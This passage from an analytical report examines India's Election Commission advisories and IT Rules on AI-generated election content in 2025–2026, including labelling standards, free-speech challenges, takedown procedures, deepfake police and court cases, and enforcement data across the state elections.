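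Some user complaints have a shorter deadline. IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), a news agency report on a government statement in August, puts it at two hours for sensitive cases. Pramod Kumar Singh's *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (2026) includes impersonation among these. A politician whose voice has been cloned may therefore do better to complain directly to the platform than to wait for an official notice.

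The ministry's October 2025 draft of the rules required the same 10% label as the Commission's advisory. The ministry later dropped that figure, and Singh reports that the final rules use a more flexible "prominent" standard, which allows for technical and creative differences. The 10% figure therefore remains only in the advisory, which has no penalty of its own. The rules carry a penalty but don't specify a size, so a video with a small platform tag might satisfy them and still break the advisory.

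The ministry's change of mind does not seem to override the Commission. The Kerala judgment slightly supports a party arguing that it does, because the government had refused to approve the voting machines in that case too. But the court said such a refusal binds the Commission where the rules require government approval, and no rule seems to require approval for an instruction to parties about labels. The IT Rules regulate platforms, and a party can comply with both standards by using the larger label.

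### Are the advisories too weak?

Sarkar and Mittal say in *Electoral Integrity in the Age of Deepfakes*, an article about West Bengal's 2026 election, that labels and removals come too late for a deepfake released just before polling. They also point to a gap in the coverage of personal accounts and private forwards. A fixed penalty might deter a party from publishing a fake on the eve of the vote, but it would do little about anonymous accounts, because someone would still have to identify who ran them.

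Advisories let the Commission act quickly. It issued three in under 18 months without waiting for Parliament, and was able to correct the vague label standard of January 2025 by the end of that year. But the need for speed doesn't explain why it didn't state the consequences of non-compliance.

Brazil's electoral authority has stronger powers than India's. Its Superior Electoral Court both runs elections and judges disputes about them. The court's February 2024 resolution on synthetic content (23.732/2024) requires labels on AI-assisted campaign material, bars chatbots that pretend to be a candidate, and gives platforms duties to remove content. A candidate who uses a banned deepfake can lose their registration or, if elected, their seat. For the 2026 elections, the court added a ban on publishing or paying to promote new AI-altered material from 72 hours before voting until 24 hours after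 it.

India's Commission couldn't adopt the harshest of those penalties by advisory. Parliament has defined what counts as a corrupt practice, and only a court can unseat a winner for one, so the Commission would be overriding the law, which the Supreme Court ruled out in 1984. It could, however, publish a scale of penalties within its existing powers so that parties know what to expect. A first missing label might bring a public notice, and repeated ones a campaigning ban for whoever approved the posts. Brazil's experience suggests that penalties may have limited effect, since researchers at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro still found it difficult to detect violations at scale in 2024.

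### Do they restrict free speech?

Article 19(1)(a) of the Constitution protects freedom of speech, and Article 19(2) lists the grounds on which a law may restrict it, such as public order, defamation and incitement to an offence. Misleading voters is not on the list. The Bombay High Court relied on Article 19(2) when it struck down 2023 amendments to the IT Rules that provided for a government unit to identify "fake, false or misleading" information about the government's business. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*, the Supreme Court refused to suspend that judgment while it hears the government's appeal.

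The Commission's May 2024 ban on "patently false, untrue or misleading" information has two weaknesses. Its wording is close to that of the 2023 rule that failed, and Article 19(2) requires restrictions on speech to be imposed by law. In *Bijoe Emmanuel v. State of Kerala* (1986), the Supreme Court held that departmental circulars with no statutory basis could not restrict free speech. The Commission could reply that its authority comes from the Constitution itself, and that it is regulating election competitors who already accept limits on spending and advertising. The Commission is also meant to be independent of the government, whereas the 2023 rules would have let the government judge statements about itself. These are good arguments for banning a deepfake that puts words in a rival's mouth, but weaker ones for banning a disputed claim about unemployment.

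Compulsory labels are easier to defend than bans because a labelled video stays online with its message intact. In the 2002 case on candidates' records, the Supreme Court also treated a voter's right to information as part of free speech. The required size of the label is more doubtful, especially for satire, where a tenth of the picture is a lot to cover with a warning viewers don't need.

The objection is strongest against fast removal by platforms. Officials say that 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral, which is plainly true of a fake released the night before a vote. But Ashwine Kumar Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, warns that platforms will rely more on automated systems, which may remove parody and political commentary, and that users get little chance to contest an order before their post disappears. Singh also reports that officials are already making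 platforms take down posts with little transparency or legal recourse.

The Supreme Court upheld an older blocking power in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015) partly because it had safeguards. Sinha (2026), in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, lists these as narrow grounds, reasoned written orders and a chance for the speaker to be heard, and argues that the newer notices bypass them. Agencies sent platforms about 298,000 links between March and July 2026, and state authorities sent 82% of them.

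Under another of the February amendments, to Rule 4(4), large platforms must use automated tools to find and block content "exactly identical" to material they have already removed after a notice, so one notice can lead to the removal of many copies. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, compared with 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the increase to automated detection of identical copies, not to more government orders. The figure covers every kind of content, so it doesn't show how much political speech was restricted.

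Several challenges are pending, though not all concern the 2026 amendments. The comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani challenged a 2025 amendment and Sahyog, the government's portal for sending notices to platforms, in the Bombay High Court, according to Supreme Today AI's *Regulation of Online Content and Intermediary Liability*. The court adjourned their petitions indefinitely on 11 September (Benwal, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*, 2026). X has asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction that it join Sahyog. LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) covered the application in August. SCC Online describes an order, apparently in the same case, requiring platforms to comply strictly with the 2026 amendments.

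The direct challenges to Rule 4(4) are in the Delhi High Court. On 19 November the court issued notice on a petition by LiveLaw (2026), a legal news site that had lost two Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings. Six days later Manu Jain of the Indian Youth Congress, the Congress party's youth wing, filed a petition over blocked posts that all carried Rahul Gandhi's name or photograph. The posts included birthday wishes and a wedding invitation, according to *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name* (Jha, 2026). If Jain is right that Meta's system treats Gandhi's name and picture as keywords, it is blocking far more than identical copies.

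Neither petition would affect the advisories, and striking down Rule 4(4) alone would leave the platforms' labels and three-hour limit in place. At a hearing on 3 December, Meta argued that the Youth Congress should have used the complaint procedure in the IT Rules first, and that the rule's validity was a matter between Jain and the government. The judges didn't rule on either argument, because Jain's main lawyer was unavailable. *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC* (Biswas, 2026) gives the next hearing date as 18 January.

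## Have the advisories been enforced, and do parties follow them?

Officials acted against more than 11,000 social media posts during the 2026 state elections, but the Commission does not appear to have formally sanctioned any party for failing to label AI-generated material. Where the legal grounds are known, police and courts that took up particular AI videos relied on other laws, such as those on forgery and defamation. Parties label some of their AI material, but nobody knows how much because nobody has checked a representative sample.

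### How a complaint reaches a platform

If a party's local page posts a fake video of a rival, the district's Media Certification and Monitoring Committee is supposed to notice it. The district's social media officer then alerts a nodal officer (a designated contact) in the state's chief electoral office. That officer passes the complaint to the Commission's nodal officers, who ask the platform to take the video down.

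In its 2024 training slides, the Election Commission of India also specifies what a request must contain. Officers have to name the clause the post violates and give the exact link, and a clip in a regional language needs a transcript translated into English, so that the platform doesn't have to ask for these details. But the clip keeps spreading while someone translates it, and the complaint goes through three offices before it reaches the platform.

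The Election Commission of India's *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026), a press note of 19 April, makes State IT Nodal Officers responsible for monitoring posts and acting on them, under authority from the Information Technology Act. A notice from an authorised officer starts the platform's three-hour limit under the IT Rules, so an urgent complaint probably no longer has to go through the Commission's headquarters.

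Both routes go through the platform rather than the party. That makes sense for a deepfake, which the platform should remove. But if a campaign video is harmless and only lacks a label, the obvious remedy is for the party to add one, and the Commission would have to write to the party separately to ask for this.

### Police and court cases

| Material | Who complained | What followed | Legal ground |
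|---|---|---|---|
| Aam Aadmi Party (AAP) spoofs of Modi and Shah, January 2025 | Unnamed complainant | Police case | Unclear; reports differ |
| Congress video of Modi and his late mother, September 2025 | A BJP official; a lawyer and others | Police case; court order to stop circulation | Forgery, insult and defamation; dignity and equality |
| Assam BJP video about Muslims, September 2025 | Congress; a former judge and a journalist | Police complaint; Supreme Court notice | Promoting enmity; hate speech |
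| Congress video of Modi and the businessman Gautam Adani, December 2025 | Adani Enterprises | Court order to remove it | Civil defamation |
| A user's video of Modi and the Chief Election Commissioner, March 2026 | The Commission | Police case against the user and X | Forgery, public mischief, identity theft and others |

The AAP case began before the first labelling advisory. The party posted the spoofs on 10 and 13 January 2025. Daily Excelsior's *AAP faces FIR for posting AI-generated videos of Modi, Shah on X* says police sources gave no details of the charges. A less reliable report, Asianet Newsable's *Delhi police file FIR against AAP over AI videos targeting PM Modi*, lists the Indian Penal Code, the Information Technology Act and the Representation of the People Act. India had replaced the Indian Penal Code six months earlier, so the list must be at least partly wrong. Neither outlet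 reported that the police had relied on the May 2024 advisory.

Congress did label the video its Bihar unit posted on 10 September 2025. The 36-second clip carried the words "AI GENERATED", according to *Congress Posts AI Generated Video Of PM Modi And His Mother* (Sruti, 2025) and Lokmat Times. In it, a character resembling Modi goes to bed after a day of "vote chori" (vote theft) and dreams of his late mother, Heeraben, who scolds him. An organiser of the BJP's election work in Delhi complained, and on 13 September the Delhi Police opened a case against unnamed persons. The charges included forgery, defamation and criminal conspiracy, according to BOOM's *FIR Filed Against Congress for AI Clip on PM Modi, Late Mother*.

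Four days later the Patna High Court told Congress and others to stop circulating the video until further orders. The petitioners had argued that the video was defamatory and broke the Representation of the People Act's limits on parties, according to The Pioneer's *Patna HC directs Congress to remove AI-generated PM video* (2025). The judges relied mainly on constitutional rights to dignity and equality, according to SCC Online's *AI generated video of PM Modi* (2025). The Commission had a lawyer in court, but the order was not based on its labelling advisory.

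So the label did not protect Congress. A forgery charge is odd when the video is labelled as artificial, but a video can be insulting even if nobody believes it is real. The Congress leader Pawan Khera denied that this one was insulting. He asked critics to point to a single disrespectful word or gesture, and said that Modi, as a politician, had to put up with the opposition's sense of humour (Northeast Herald, 2025).

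The BJP's Assam unit posted its video, "Assam Without BJP", on 15 September. It showed Muslims seizing land and taking over landmarks, claimed a "90% Muslim population" and told viewers to choose their vote carefully. The 2011 census put the Muslim share at 34%, as SabrangIndia's *Manufactured Realities* pointed out. Congress filed a police complaint alleging conspiracy, promoting enmity between groups and a violation of the Model Code. It also asked the State Election Commission, which is separate from the Election Commission of India, to have the video removed. The state commission was running an election to the Bodoland Territorial Council, a regional authority within Assam. The advisories cover elections run by the Election Commission of India, so they probably did not apply.

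A former High Court judge, Anjana Prakash, and the journalist Qurban Ali challenged the same video in the Supreme Court as part of a hate-speech case. The court issued notice on 7 October, a first step that requires the other side to respond (Verdictum's *Supreme Court Agrees To Hear Plea Seeking Take Down Of Video* (2025)). Bar and Bench reported that the video had about 4.6 million views by then. The judges later reserved their decision on the hate-speech petitions. Pijush Hazarika, a BJP minister in Assam, defended the video as a warning about illegal immigration.

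The December case was a private lawsuit. A civil judge in Gujarat gave Congress and four of its leaders 48 hours to take down a video of Modi talking to Adani, and told X and Google to remove it if the defendants did not (The Hitavada's *Gujarat court orders Cong to remove deepfake video of Modi and Adani* (2025)).

In Kerala, the Commission prompted the police to act. On 25 March 2026, a user on X posted a 77-second AI video mocking the Commission over a 2019 letter to parties. The letter bore the seal of the BJP's Kerala unit instead of the Commission's, which the Commission had called a clerical error. That night, after sending X a removal notice on the Commission's instructions, the police opened a case against the user and X, according to Kerala Kaumudi. The charges included forgery, attempting to influence an election and, under the Information Technology Act, identity theft. The party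 advisories could hardly have been the legal basis, since the account did not belong to a party. The video was still online the following evening, The Wire reported, well past the three hours that the IT Rules allow for removal after a valid notice.

Police kept opening cases after the elections. In July 2026 the Hyderabad police named Meta's India head, Arun Srinivas, and several users in a case over AI videos of Modi, according to the OECD's *Meta India Head Investigated Over AI-Generated Videos of PM Modi* (2026). *FIR Filed Over AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Targeting Indian Officials* (2026) reports that the Maharashtra police opened another case over videos of Modi and the minister Piyush Goyal after BJP officials complained. Both accounts are short AI-written summaries in the OECD's incident database, and neither mentions the advisories.

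### The Commission's figures for spring 2026

In its April press note, the Commission reported that officials had acted on over 11,000 posts and links since 15 March, the day it announced the five elections. That is about 310 a day. "Acted upon" covers removals, police cases, clarifications and rebuttals. The Commission did not break down the total, so it could include posts that are still online with an official correction. Some newspapers missed the difference between action and removal. Telangana Today's *11,000 posts removed as ECI flags AI-generated election content* (2026) reported all of them as removed.

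The Commission also did not disclose how many of the posts involved AI. It listed Model Code violations, threats to law and order, and "false narratives" about the polling process, none of which requires AI. The total therefore doesn't measure how often officials enforced the AI advisories.

The other figure concerns C-Vigil, an app through which anyone can report a breach of the Model Code. People lodged 323,099 complaints between 15 March and 19 April, and officials resolved 310,393 of them within the 100 minutes allowed. The Commission reported this as 96.01%, although its numbers give 96.07%. C-Vigil takes every kind of Model Code complaint, including those about posters and cash handouts, and the Commission published no separate figure for AI-generated videos. Establishing whether a video is AI-generated and who made it takes different work from sending someone to look at an illegal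 poster.

### What journalists and researchers found

*AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* (2026), by the news site The Quint, reported at least 19 AI-generated videos from January to April about the elections in Assam, West Bengal, Kerala and Tamil Nadu. The Quint's fact-checking team found them through keyword searches. Neither users nor platforms had labelled any of them. Official BJP, Congress and DMK accounts had shared several. Some were attacks, such as a BJP video of Rahul Gandhi and the Congress politician Gaurav Gogoi running away from a crowd. Others presented manifestos or celebrated a burial site in Assam becoming a World Heritage Site.

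The manifesto videos are the clearest breaches of the labelling rule. The Quint found nothing deceptive in them, so a party had little to lose by adding a label, yet the videos had none. The Quint wrote that it remained to be seen whether the Commission would act. There is no sign that it did, though a private warning to a party could have gone unreported.

A much larger study came from the Foundation Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy (DAHRD), an advocacy group in the Netherlands. It examined over 2,400 posts about Assam on Facebook, Instagram and X from November 2025 to early April 2026 and judged 432 of them likely to be AI-generated. Those 432 posts had 45.4 million views and included 31 deepfakes of Gogoi, some of which showed him singing Pakistan's national anthem. DAHRD also counted 119 alleged breaches of the Model Code, 15 of them on the personal account of the BJP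 chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, and found that none had led to a public removal, warning or penalty.

*The Reel Election* (Rizwan, 2026), a BOOM article, summarises the study, but some of the numbers seem inconsistent. Most of the AI posts reportedly carried no disclosure, yet the number counted as unlabelled, 64 on Facebook and 108 on Instagram, is only 172 of the 432. DAHRD also used its own criteria to detect AI content, including visible flaws such as unnatural lip movements. These criteria would miss the best fakes and might wrongly flag some badly compressed real footage.

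A single Instagram account, Politooons, accounted for 40.2 million of the views, or 88%. DAHRD considers it a coordinated operation that promotes the BJP's themes, but the advisories don't require the account to label anything if the party neither runs it nor commissions its videos. Most of this audience might therefore have seen the same unlabelled videos even if every official account in Assam had fully complied.

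Two other investigations covered the BJP's own accounts. Alt News (2026), a fact-checking site, described a series of AI videos posted on the party's official West Bengal handles in March and April. In one, from 10 April, a woman votes for the rival Trinamool Congress and her sari turns into a hijab. Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, found several dozen BJP videos from December 2025 that combined generative AI with anti-Muslim or anti-Bangladeshi messages in Assam and West Bengal. Both reports focused on what the videos depicted rather than on whether they were labelled.

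The findings show that official accounts of at least three big parties ignored the rule, and that the Commission's threat of strict monitoring had not stopped them. They don't give a compliance rate, which would require counting the labels on all the AI material that parties posted, or on a random sample of it. The Quint looked specifically for unlabelled videos, so all 19 it found lacked a label. If official handles had posted ten of those, their compliance rate would be zero if they had posted no other AI videos, but 99% if they had posted 1,000 in total and labelled the rest.

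### Does enforcement favour the ruling party?

Opposition politicians think enforcement is uneven. Two videos from September 2025 met different responses. Congress's labelled video led to a police case within three days and a court order within a week. The Assam BJP's video, arguably far more inflammatory, was apparently still online three weeks later when the Supreme Court issued notice. Scroll's *Congress accuses Assam BJP of 'spreading venom' through AI-generated video* (2025) quotes Supriya Shrinate of Congress asking whether the Chief Election Commissioner, Gyanesh Kumar, would remain a "mute spectator". The Commission had not responded to the Assam BJP's video when The Wire (2025) covered it.

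But the Commission brought neither case. The Delhi Police, which acted against both AAP and Congress, answers to the home ministry under Amit Shah, so the comparison is better evidence about the police than about the Commission. Nizam Pasha, a lawyer for the hate-speech petitioners, similarly argued in the Supreme Court that India has enough laws, but that agencies are reluctant to use them when the alleged offender is linked to a ruling party (Eastern Mirror).

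The Kerala case reflects worse on the Commission, which had the police act within a day against a video that mocked it. In the same week, X told a journalist, Piyush Rai, and a Congress politician, Ruchira Chaturvedi, that the Kerala police wanted their posts about the 2019 letter removed. Chaturvedi called such notices "a routine weapon to censor social media", according to The Wire (2026). Kerala's chief minister, Pinarayi Vijayan, said the police were no longer under his control during the election and that the Commission should keep out of such decisions. The police replied that the AI video could mislead the public and damage the credibility of constitutional bodies (Onmanorama, *Kerala Police register case over AI-generated video targeting PM, ECI*, 2026).

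One fair excuse for the Commission's difference in speed is that the Model Code was in force in Kerala for the election there, but not in Assam the previous September. However, the Code did apply when BJP handles posted the West Bengal videos in April 2026. It forbids appeals to communal feelings for votes, and there is no report of the Commission acting on those posts. Alt News published its article before voting began, so the article could not have recorded any later action.

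On labels alone, the evidence points to leniency towards everyone. Congress and the DMK also left them off, with no known consequences.

Kumar defends the Commission by saying that all its actions follow the Constitution, election law and its own written instructions. IANS's *ECI Actions Based on Constitution and Electoral Laws* (2026) reports that he repeated this to the Commission's media officers in July 2026. This defence answers a charge of illegality better than a charge of bias, because officials could follow the law in every case they took up and still choose the cases unfairly.

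### Early videos and missing data

DAHRD argues that the rules took effect too late, because the first wave of AI posts in Assam had spread before official oversight began. Its study starts in November 2025, four months before the Code applied. The campaign's most notorious video also appeared during those four months. In February 2026 the Assam BJP posted footage of Sarma shooting at a picture of two men in skullcaps, one of them Gogoi, and deleted it after an outcry. Later that month the Supreme Court declined to hear petitions over Sarma's alleged hate speech and sent the petitioners to the High Court in Assam (Rajagopal's *Himanta hate speech video* (2026)).

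The Commission has not explained whether its October 2025 advisory covers the months before it announces an election. Its legal authority would be weaker in those months, because Article 324 gives it control of elections and not of politics in general. A rule that applied all the time would also permanently restrict parties' speech. The uncertainty about this period also makes the 119 alleged breaches harder to interpret, since any that DAHRD dated to before 15 March were not breaches of the Code at the time.

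Tushar Panchal, a political consultant, argues that nobody can reconcile the Commission's 11,000 actions with the independent findings, because it has published no method, no baseline and no record of what happened to each post. Panchal runs WarRoom Strategies, a consultancy that has itself produced synthetic or AI-assisted campaign material, and he discloses that some of the rules he proposes would regulate his own industry. His criticism still holds, and anyone can check it against the press note. The Commission has published detailed statistics on voters and turnout since 1952, so it is clearly able to compile detailed data. It does not appear to have replied to him.

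### Preparing for the 2027 elections

Uttar Pradesh, Punjab, Uttarakhand, Goa and Manipur are due to vote in early 2027. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have issued a new AI advisory for them, so the October 2025 one still applies. In November it sent the five states an instruction on a different subject, telling retired officials whom state governments had re-employed to stay out of campaigning (Hindustan Times' *ECI extends neutrality restrictions re-employed officials in poll-bound states* (2026)).

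The Commission has been training its media officers. Over 260 attended a one-day conference on 3 July 2026. It included practical sessions on misinformation, and Election Commissioner Vivek Joshi warned that deepfakes erode trust in institutions (ANI's *CEC Gyanesh Kumar Urges ECI to Prevent Misinformation* (2026)). About 200 more officers, from ten states and territories, attended a second conference five days later.

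Unnamed intelligence officials told Nanjappa in October that hostile groups normally release five to ten political deepfakes a day and could release 100 to 150 a day as the elections approach, to overwhelm fact-checkers. They were most worried about Punjab, Manipur and rural Uttar Pradesh. They gave no evidence for these guesses. Even the higher figure is below the roughly 310 posts a day that officials handled in spring 2026, though checking a video takes longer than answering a false rumour. The bigger difficulty is that the intelligence officials expect much of the rural material to spread through WhatsApp forwards and cloned-voice calls, which have no public link for an election officer to include in a removal request.
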